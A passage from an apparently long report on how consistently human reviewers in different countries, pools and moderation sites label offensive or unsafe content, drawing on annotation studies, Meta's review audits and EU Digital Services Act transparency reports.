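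Two members of Lee's team then looked for likely causes of disagreement in 400 posts that the countries had labeled differently. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors such as personal bias on a divisive topic. The two agreed only moderately in their first judgments (a kappa of 0.56), so the percentages are rough. Even so, some differences between countries may not reflect different values. For example, every country except South Africa labeled a racist joke about Harlem hateful. Someone who didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood could easily miss the insult, and would probably change the label once told.

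### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected the largest of the eight datasets for *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest used their own.

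Agreement, corrected for chance, was very low everywhere, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and everyone else. This was partly because of how the comments were chosen. Half came from those on which earlier reviewers were likely to disagree, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. On these comments, coming from the same region increased agreement only a little. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with outsiders ranged from 1.00 in the Sinosphere (Davani and colleagues' term for the Chinese-influenced region) to 1.36 in Sub-Saharan Africa, with North America at 1.31.

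Regions also differed in average strictness. Saakyan and colleagues fitted their model to the same ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, and found these averages:

| Cultural zone | Average offensiveness rating |
|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 1.19 |
| Latin America | 1.18 |
| Protestant Europe | 1.05 |
| West and South Asia | 1.04 |
| English-speaking | 0.89 |
| Confucian | 0.70 |

The widest gap, between the African-Islamic and Confucian zones, is about half a point.

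On individual comments, the regions did not always follow this order or divide into Western and non-Western. Majorities in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab region found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, India and its neighbours, the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa did not. A comment about same-sex marriage and God's law split the regions the same way, except that the majority in the Indian region found it offensive and the majority in Oceania did not. Davani and colleagues chose these comments because they split the regions most, and each region supplied only about four votes per comment on average, so chance could account for part of either split. Across the whole set, the regions disagreed more on comments that mentioned social groups than on other comments.

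Reviewers could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians are unlikely to have had more trouble with English comments, so they may have been more willing to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues removed these answers before comparing regions, but they could not remove ratings from people who were confused and guessed. Some apparent differences in what people find offensive may therefore be differences in understanding.

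### Which harms are worst?

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, from clickbait to child exploitation, rather than individual posts. Each person saw a random half of the kinds and, for each one, named the fine that the person posting it deserved and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any number, and one proposed a fine of $10^17. The researchers capped extreme answers, rescaled everyone's answers to the same range, and ranked the harms for each country.

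The rankings had a lot in common, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Brazil's ranking was closest to that of the United States. Harms to vulnerable groups, such as children, generally ranked high, while spam and other platform abuse ranked near the bottom everywhere.

Countries still differed widely on particular harms. For 18 of the 66 harms, at least two countries' rankings were 33 or more places apart, half the length of the list. The sale of marijuana had the widest spread across all eight countries. Sexual content had a median rank of 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam, while illegal or restricted goods had a median of 48.5 in Egypt and 23 in Vietnam. The sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury each had a gap of 45 places. Participants answered in their country's main language, so translation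 may explain part of these gaps.

Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest harms and least about those in the middle. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a harm can rank near the top overall only if nearly every country ranks it there. But few harms would have ranked near either end if the countries' rankings had nothing in common.

The rescaling made answers in different currencies comparable, but it also removed any tendency for one country to demand heavier penalties in general. The rankings therefore show which harms each country would deal with first, but not which country is stricter overall.

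People in different countries can also differ over labels that carry no moral judgment. In *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 5,174 gamers about video game labels. They found that gamers in different countries understood some labels differently, for both cultural and linguistic reasons. Models that predict these labels also worked better when trained on data from around the world than on data from a single country. A label such as "harmful" probably leaves at least as much room for interpretation as one for a video game.

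### What a country stands for

In all these comparisons, a country or group of countries is a crude substitute for a culture. Singapore, for example, has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, which Lee and colleagues did not compare. The quadrants are even cruder, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that one of them combines the Confucian and Orthodox European zones.

Some reviewers have moved from the country where they were born, but a developer that sorts reviewers by site knows only where they work now. In the one dataset with a wide range of both birthplaces and countries of residence, reviewers' birthplaces predicted their safety ratings slightly better than their current countries did.

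A zone's average can hide differences between men and women that reverse from one zone to another. In the *D3CODE* ratings, women rated comments about a quarter of a point more offensive than men did in the English-speaking zone, but about a quarter of a point less offensive in the Confucian zone. If one country's pool is mostly male and another's is mostly female, their ratings could therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with either country as a whole.

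Volunteers recruited online are not a cross-section of their countries. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported reading and writing English very well. In their sample, 60% of the reviewers from Sub-Saharan Africa were aged 30 or under, compared with 31% in Oceania. Young, online, English-speaking people in Lagos and Sydney may well have more in common than the wider populations do. If so, the true differences between populations are larger than the measured ones. This matters less to a developer than to a sociologist, because developers often recruit their own reviewers in much the same way.

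A bigger difference from commercial review is that none of these participants had a contractor's training. They had at most a short definition and some examples, so their answers were mostly their own opinions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech, reviewers agreed much more when they had a detailed guideline. A good guideline might also shrink the gaps between countries, although that experiment did not compare countries.

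### Differences between individuals

Some researchers think the emphasis on countries is misplaced. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) put their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about demographic groups in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, named after the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from a group's average. They built a model that took account of reviewers' groups, but argued against that approach. Saakyan and colleagues cite *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a reviewer's own behaviour predicts their labels better than their demographic group does. Orlikowski's two papers are about demographics, so they apply to countries only by analogy.

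Differences within one country can be large. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be waiting. All the reviewers lived in the United States. Of the 23 Black reviewers, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White reviewers.

Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about moral values and sorted them into six groups by their answers. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, a wider range than within the eight regions. Only some of the six groups had higher agreement than the regional groups.

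In the *D3CODE* ratings, where a reviewer comes from is a poor guide to how they will rate a comment. The largest gap between zone averages was 0.49 points, while a reviewer's strictness typically differed from their own zone's average by 0.64 points. If strictness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reviewer from the Confucian zone would be stricter than one from the African-Islamic zone about three times in ten, even though these zones are the furthest apart.

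This is compatible with the finding that country changes labels, because a label usually depends on a majority, and a small shift in the average rating can change the majority. Within a zone, ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which includes both differences in reviewers' strictness and their passing reactions. If half of all reviewers in the two zones together would flag a comment, a gap of 0.49 points means that about 58% in the African-Islamic zone would flag it and 42% in the Confucian zone, again assuming a bell curve. For a comment that 95% of reviewers would flag overall, the figures would be about 97% and 93%, so both zones would give it the same label.

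Individuals also disagree most about borderline items. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found more agreement at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Adding reviewers makes decisions on these items more consistent within a zone. A panel of five from the African-Islamic zone would flag the borderline comment 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so 95% of the time. In the Confucian zone, the same increase would reduce the chance of flagging it from 35% to 5%. Larger panels average out the differences between individuals but not those between zones, so the two zones would disagree about the comment almost every time.

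## What besides country makes reviewer pools diverge?

Two pools in the same country can also judge differently, because contractors recruit different people and train, pay and manage them differently. Separating these effects from the effect of country requires a study that varies both, such as one Google researchers ran on chatbot safety.

### Two countries and two recruitment pools

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had people in India and the United States judge 990 conversations with a chatbot. They recruited reviewers in each country from two platforms, which they call Pool 1 and Pool 2. About 40 people judged each conversation by answering 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, marking it safe, unsafe or unsure on each. The team repeated the exercise four months later. Each round had 96 reviewers, and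 19 people took part in both.

To compare two reviewers, Aroyo and colleagues coded each reviewer's answers about a conversation as a string of 72 ones and zeros, three for each question, and measured how many positions differed. A different answer to one question changes two positions, so a distance of 0.018 means two reviewers differed on less than one question per conversation. The table gives the average distance between members of the same group in the second round.

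| Group | Reviewers | Distance within the group | Questions answered differently, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Pool 1 | 32 | 0.018 | 0.7 |
| United States, Pool 2 | 12 | 0.043 | 1.6 |
| India, Pool 1 | 40 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| India, Pool 2 | 12 | 0.082 | 2.9 |

On these figures, the pool matters about as much as the country. Americans in Pool 2 differed from one another almost as much as Indians in Pool 1 did. But the groups are small, and the overall difference between the pools was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract mentions significant differences between platforms, but its results section does not support this. In India's Pool 2, the average distance was 0.123 among men and 0.050 among women. Each of that group's 12 members is in a sixth of its pairs, so one or two unusual or careless men could explain much of the group's 0.082.

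The distances measure how uniform each group was, not whether the groups shared a standard. They also don't correct for chance, so the Americans in Pool 1 may have agreed so well partly because they rarely flagged anything.

Reviewers split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. The usual panel of three to five people could label any of these conversations safe or unsafe, depending on who was on it.

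### Reviewers who contradict themselves

Some of this disagreement is reviewers contradicting themselves. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These counts are hard to interpret because Aroyo and colleagues do not give the number of repeated answers. The average reviewer judged about 410 conversations per round and answered 25 questions on each, which comes to roughly 10,000 answers. A reviewer with ten contradictions may therefore have been very consistent, though the one with 3,199 clearly was not.

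*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) measured how often reviewers repeat their own answers. Sixteen American crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time overall, with task averages from 69.2% for judging the sentiment of a text to 80.5% for a grammatical task. Every worker scored between 67.5% and 81.5%, so no single bad reviewer was responsible for the inconsistency. The researchers picked items that earlier reviewers had disagreed about, so self-consistency on ordinary items is probably higher.

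Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent reviewers were with themselves.

### A limit on agreement between sites

Low self-consistency limits how far two sites can agree. Suppose reviewer A flags a particular post with probability a, reviewer B flags it with probability b, and both judge it afresh each time. Then:

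probability that A and B agree = average self-consistency of A and B − (a − b)²

Suppose two reviewers would each flag a post 80% of the time, and every answer is independent. Each has a 68% chance of repeating an earlier answer, and they have the same chance of agreeing with each other. If one would flag it only 50% of the time, their average self-consistency is 59% and their agreement is 50%. The gap of 9 percentage points is the square of the difference between their flagging rates (0.3² = 0.09). Because a square is never negative, two reviewers' expected agreement cannot exceed their average self-consistency, even if their standards are identical.

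A developer that finds 70% raw agreement between two sites should therefore compare it with the reviewers' self-consistency rather than with 100%. In Abercrombie and colleagues' task on offensive language, people matched their own earlier answers 74.4% of the time and one another's 68.3% of the time. By the formula, this 6.1-point difference corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between two people's chances of flagging the same post, which is still substantial.

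A panel's majority verdict is more stable over time than an individual reviewer's answers. In Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran's *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), 22 German speakers fluent in English labeled 96 posts as hateful or not, then labeled them again at least two weeks later. Individuals repeated 74.5% of their answers, while the majority verdict stayed the same on 88.4% of posts.

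### Guidelines and contractors

The best evidence on guideline wording is the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which only the detailed guideline raised agreement. They randomly assigned reviewers to the three sets of instructions, so the difference probably came from the instructions rather than the people. Reviewers given only a short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as those giving personal opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views. A contractor that shortens a developer's guideline could easily lead its reviewers to do the same.

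Adding pictures to instructions can help reviewers more than adding text. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), 298 employees of annotation companies and 518 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, marked up medical images. Longer written instructions helped little or not at all, while adding pictures reduced severe errors by 34% among the companies' employees and by 14% among the MTurk workers. But in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), where people highlighted the words that justified a label, their choices varied widely under vague instructions even when they had examples.

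The medical images also show that pools can respond differently to the same guideline. With the same minimal instructions, the median accuracy score was 0.93 out of 1 for the companies and 0.67 for MTurk. *Quality Assured* (2024) similarly reports that about 20% of the annotated images from MTurk were spam, compared with none from the companies. The companies' own quality checks added little, so their advantage probably came mainly from whom they hired and how they trained those workers. Images like these have right answers, unlike many questions about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

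### Working language

Many reviewers work in a second language. Bilingual reviewers in a study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran repeated 76.9% of their answers when a post reappeared in the other language and 72.3% when it reappeared in the same one. The researchers had expected less consistency after a switch, because psychologists have found that swearwords and taboo words feel weaker in a second language.

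The German versions of the posts caused slightly more disagreement, even though German was the reviewers' first language. Their majority verdicts matched the dataset's original labels on 74.0% of the English versions and 68.9% of the German ones. The translation may have made some posts more ambiguous. The experiment used only 96 posts, so it could have missed a modest effect of working in a second language.

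### Pay and speed

Paying by the task can change how much work people do, apparently more in some countries than in others. In *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) asked people to label images for a machine-learning system and let them stop after ten without losing their base pay. An extra 5 cents for every ten images increased the number labeled by 109.5% in Britain but only 19.9% in China. The two groups were also recruited differently, the British through a paid research platform and the Chinese through student networks.

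In a later experiment, Medvedev and colleagues removed that problem by randomly giving bilingual people in India the task in English or Hindi. Money increased effort more than a psychological incentive did, by 52% in English and 27% in Hindi. Reviewers at two sites with identical piece rates might therefore work at quite different speeds. All these figures measure effort, not the quality of the work.

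Evidence on whether higher pay improves accuracy is mixed. A review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, cites several studies in which higher pay did not make MTurk workers more accurate. But Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that the amount and structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention. A worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* also says that people will probably rush through an underpaid task.

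*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected satisfaction and dropout but not performance. It suggests this is because MTurk clients can reject poor work, so workers have to maintain their standards even when pay is low. Low pay could still make a pool less consistent by driving out experienced reviewers.

### Fatigue and drift

Agreement can also decline during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Over seven batches, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students also began giving the same label many times in a row, possibly because they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

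The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. Speed did not explain the decline in agreement across batches. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

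Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who work at the same time are in a similar frame of mind, but there are other possible explanations. The students worked close together in time mainly in the early batches, when they were also fresh, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue. Three people who label 901 tweets within a minute of one another may well also be sitting in the same room and talking.

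Severe fatigue within a single session seems rare, at least on easy tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analyzed 2,571 crowdworkers who each labeled 200 small photographs. Their accuracy averaged 94.9%, and only 18 of them dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves.

A reviewer's standards can also shift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked passages in research papers as annoying or not. One marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate showed no trend within either batch. The two reviewers gave the same label to 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats, so a reviewer can be fairly self-consistent on repeats even when their flagging rate nearly doubles.

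Another possible cause is the mix of items that a pool receives. People who look for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it, but some experiments have found the reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction can depend on whether people are told after each judgment if they were right. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reading X-rays were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more willing. If the same holds for harmful content, reviewers at two sites could come to apply the same guideline differently because one site receives mostly innocent posts and the other mostly suspicious ones, or because only one gets regular feedback.

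### Strain shared across a site

Bad working conditions would matter more if they shifted all reviewers' judgments at a site in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that reviewers under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. They propose an audit to check for this but have not measured any such effect. The evidence of distress they cite comes mostly from content moderation. Their most direct test would check whether the preference grows with exposure to disturbing material, which requires data that only developers and contractors have.

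Such a shift would be a systematic difference, which more labels cannot remove. Their arithmetic shows how large it could be:

observed preference = undistorted preference + (share of affected judgments × size of the shift)

If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes reviewers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. Shared conditions also make the reviewers' judgments less independent. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Together they provide as much information as about 48 independent reviewers. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for people who compare chatbot answers.

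### Whom does a filter remove?

Dropping unreliable reviewers is common and can change the results considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reviewers' answers often don't reflect real preferences. They analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the more inconsistent half of the reviewers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining half was also stricter, with average ratings about 13 points higher.

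Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than with repeated items. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods therefore looks inconsistent, while someone who gives both 90 looks consistent. Filtering on this measure could remove people who draw careful distinctions and keep those who condemn a whole topic, which would help explain why the "consistent" reviewers were stricter.

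Some of the changed verdicts probably have nothing to do with consistency, because the verdicts came from simulated panels of five, which vary from one draw to the next. In the appendix's simulation, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed 11.

Other results in the same paper are harder to explain as unusual views. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The first person may have been attentive but had no real opinion about a routine greeting. The second was probably careless or confused by the technical wording.

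Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so their filter probably does not exclude any particular social group. It could still remove unusual opinions, which people in any group can hold. They did not test whether filtering improves the reward model.

Repeating items is a fairer test, because someone with unusual but settled views will usually give the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed a similar rule for items. Under their rule, an item is subjective if reviewers disagree with one another but not with themselves, and if they also contradict themselves, either the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. But two experts who sorted the items by hand often disagreed with each other, and their categories did not match the rule's predictions. Even a careful reviewer may answer an ambiguous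 item differently the second time, so self-consistency is a more reasonable basis for judging reviewers when they have repeated many items of varying difficulty.

Repeated questions also miss some careless reviewers, since someone who marks everything safe never contradicts themselves. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) apparently released the data from both rounds of the US-India study, which had 173 reviewers, and removed 13 of them for poor work. In a companion set of 350 conversations, they removed 19 of 123 reviewers, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Attention checks, another common safeguard, are not enough on their own. In the bilingual experiment, one reviewer who passed every check repeated only 20% of their earlier answers, far fewer than someone tossing a coin would.

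## How consistent is human review in large content moderation operations?

Social media companies have spent years trying to hold reviewers in different places to one standard. Meta has described its system in the most detail. According to Meta (2022), its contractors employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites, working in over 50 languages. The reviewers' guideline is prescriptive, but outsiders can't easily tell how consistently they apply it, because Meta publishes a good deal about its procedures but very little about results at individual sites.

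### One rulebook, separate queues

Facebook publishes its Community Standards, but its reviewers also use longer internal guidelines. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona. Facebook changed or clarified their rules almost daily, and they had another 15,000 words of guidance on difficult questions. For example, "I hate all men" broke the rules, but after an update in January 2019 it was acceptable from someone who mentioned a recent break-up. If two sites learned of such a change on different days, they would apply different standards until both had learned of it.

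One reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, left up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilized. He found it offensive, but the policy did not protect autism the way it protected race and gender. On that post at least, the prescriptive guideline worked as intended, because he followed the company's judgment instead of his own.

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software matches each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, then ranks the posts by urgency. A Tagalog post reported at night in the Philippines may go to a Tagalog speaker in another time zone. Posts from Mexico go to Mexican reviewers rather than Spaniards, who might miss local slurs or references. Reviewers anywhere can decide nudity cases because language matters less. Each reviewer works through a queue and can pass difficult cases to specialists at the company, according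 to Meta's *How review teams work*.

This routing sends most posts to people who can understand them, but as a result, sites rarely judge the same posts. As with NVIDIA's two contractors, a site that looks stricter may simply receive different material.

### What an accuracy score measures

Two reviewers should in theory always make the same decision about a post, but Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* concedes that judgments can vary where a policy is not prescriptive enough. The company therefore audits a sample of decisions. Newton describes how this worked in Phoenix in 2019:

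1. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of the 1,500 or so decisions that a reviewer made each week.
2. A quality checker, also employed by Cognizant, judged the same posts.
3. Facebook's own staff audited some of the checker's decisions, and the combined results produced an accuracy score. Reviewers lost marks if they removed the right post for the wrong reason.

Facebook's accuracy target was 95%. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton was writing. At 92%, a reviewer would get about 120 decisions a week wrong by Facebook's standard.

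Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, regularly missed its target score of 98%, according to a summary of a later report in the local newspaper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Its score of 92% was the lowest in North America. Public comparisons between sites are rare, but this one doesn't establish that Tampa's reviewers applied a different standard, since their queues may have been harder.

An individual's weekly score is also very noisy. With 55 audited decisions a week, a reviewer whose true accuracy was 95% would score below 92% about one week in seven by chance. This noise mostly averages out across a whole site. Phoenix had about 1,000 reviewers, so a week's audits would cover about 55,000 decisions and measure the site's average accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point.

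The more serious weakness is that accuracy here means agreement with an auditor. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. Reviewers and checkers at one site can easily come to misread the rules in the same way, and only the second audit, by Facebook's staff, could reveal the error. How well that worked depended on how many of the checkers' decisions Facebook re-examined, which Newton does not report. An outside advisory group thought the audits were well designed, provided that the company carried them out as described, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The group endorsed the plan, which does not establish how consistent the reviewers were.

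### How reviewers' decisions train the filters

Reviewers' decisions also shape the automated filters that handle most posts. Meta (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. A new model's predictions are often uncertain, so reviewers make the final decision. The model learns from each decision and becomes more accurate after thousands of them.

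The filters also act on posts that match, or nearly match, one already found to break the rules. This is useful against a viral hoax, which may reappear millions of times. But a single wrong decision could affect many posts if the filter treats the post as a known violation and removes the copies too. Consistent differences between sites could also spread through filters trained on reviewers' decisions. If the reviewers of one language are unusually strict, the filter will probably be strict in that language too.

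Meta says that under an earlier way of choosing posts for review, many human decisions did little to improve its technology. It now puts the most harmful posts first, partly so that its filters improve faster. Each decision may now improve the filters more, but posts chosen for their likely harm are a poor sample for estimating how often reviewers make mistakes on ordinary posts.

### When the queue has the wrong dialect

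Routing by language works badly when speakers of one language can't always understand each other. Arabic is the best-known case. Everyday speech in Morocco differs greatly from that in Iraq or the Gulf. In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a human rights review of Meta's conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. It also found that Meta tended to remove too much in Arabic and leave up too much in Hebrew. Meta also had a filter for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it would have treated the two languages differently even with perfect routing.

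Reviewers can make mistakes because they don't know a dialect, rather than because their values differ. For example, someone might report a post in Moroccan Arabic, which the software identifies only as Arabic and sends to an Egyptian reviewer. The post contains a word that is a harmless nickname in one place and a slur in another. The reviewers Newton met spent less than 30 seconds on each post, which left little time to look anything up. The Egyptian reviewer may remove an innocent joke or leave up an insult, and an auditor who also speaks Egyptian Arabic may well agree with the decision.

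*Think Outside the Data* (2025), an interview study that includes Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in north-west Africa, argues that harmful posts in the languages of poorer countries often stay up while moderation systems remove harmless ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It interviewed reviewers, company representatives and users, among others, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. The group calls all four languages "low resource", meaning that they have too little training data to build accurate AI models. Filters are therefore least able to compensate for bad routing in the languages where bad routing is most likely.

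Translating posts for reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the originals.

Meta says its review software now highlights slurs according to the region where the review takes place. This could help reviewers with local words, but the highlights may be wrong for posts from other regions. In March 2026 the company said that its newer AI systems covered the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could recognize regional slang and code words. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for individual dialects, so there is no way to check whether Meta would now handle the Moroccan post better.

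### How many reviewers each language has

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to disclose how many reviewers they have for each official EU language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compares these disclosures with the amount of content in each language. Its figures cover summer 2023 to autumn 2024. It estimates the amount of content on X (formerly Twitter) from 375 million tweets and on YouTube from a random sample of about 26,000 videos.

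YouTube, Meta and TikTok had reviewers for nearly all official EU languages, but the smaller platforms did not. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, an account of the same study, about 16 million X users in the EU (14% of its users there) had no reviewer for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%).

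Staffing was also uneven among the languages that platforms did cover. X had 27 reviewers for every million daily posts in English. Arabic and Spanish each had about 7% of that rate, and Portuguese about 9%. Italian had about as many reviewers as Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube spread its reviewers more evenly. Most EU languages had more reviewers relative to their content than English did, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese averaged only 55% of the English level.

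X reported a single reviewer for Bulgarian, so it had no second reviewer in that language to check the work or measure agreement against.

Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that English is only a convenient baseline, and it may itself have too few reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which shares some of their authors, estimated how much exposure to hate speech X's reported number of reviewers could prevent. It simulated a system in which a filter ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and reviewers start at the top. The reviewers would prevent 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages. They would reduce it substantially in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. About 1,000 reviewers would be enough to prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly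 because the filters were worse at detecting hate speech in Arabic.

Twitter's enforcement was less closely tied to language. Native speakers had labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. The researchers found no clear relation between a tweet's language and its chance of removal. Because hateful tweets are rare, the researchers could have detected only large differences. The result is still a reason not to treat staffing as a measure of enforcement, since extra reviewers make little difference if hateful posts never reach their queues.

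### The first harmonized reports

Platforms used to choose their own format for reports under the Digital Services Act. Since early 2026, they have had to use a common template with the same categories (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems in the reports of all eight social media platforms it examined.

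The reports include error rates, but only for automated systems. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. The law also requires a breakdown by language, which many platforms did not supply. These are some of the overall figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
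| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | all 24 official EU languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | all 24 official EU languages |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | by country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | by country |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | by country |

Facebook could miss nearly half of all violations and still appear perfectly accurate. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, a filter that misses half of the violations and makes few other errors is still right about more than 99.99% of posts. YouTube's recall would mean that its filter caught 3 in every 2,000 violations, while its recall for advertisements was 0.9996. It seems more likely that the company calculated the two figures differently than that its filters differ so much.

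The platforms report the number of human reviewers for each language, but no equivalent error rates for them. The counts are also hard to use. A person who speaks three languages may count three times, and X reported more reviewers proficient in English than it had reviewers in total. Meta reported all of its reviewers as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also review posts from outside the EU. YouTube added 6,024 "language-agnostic" reviewers without explaining what they do. Because the template counts reviewers by language and not by site or contractor, its data can't be used to tell whether two sites apply the same policy differently.

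Platforms must also send a record of each restriction they impose to a public database, and the two sources often disagree. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions that it took against users' content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contains only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet they marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, although it supposedly took most of those decisions on the day that the post appeared. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell whether these gaps come from errors or from different readings of the rules. (Eight companies applying one reporting template have, in effect, the same trouble as eight reviewer pools applying one guideline.)

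### What contested decisions reveal

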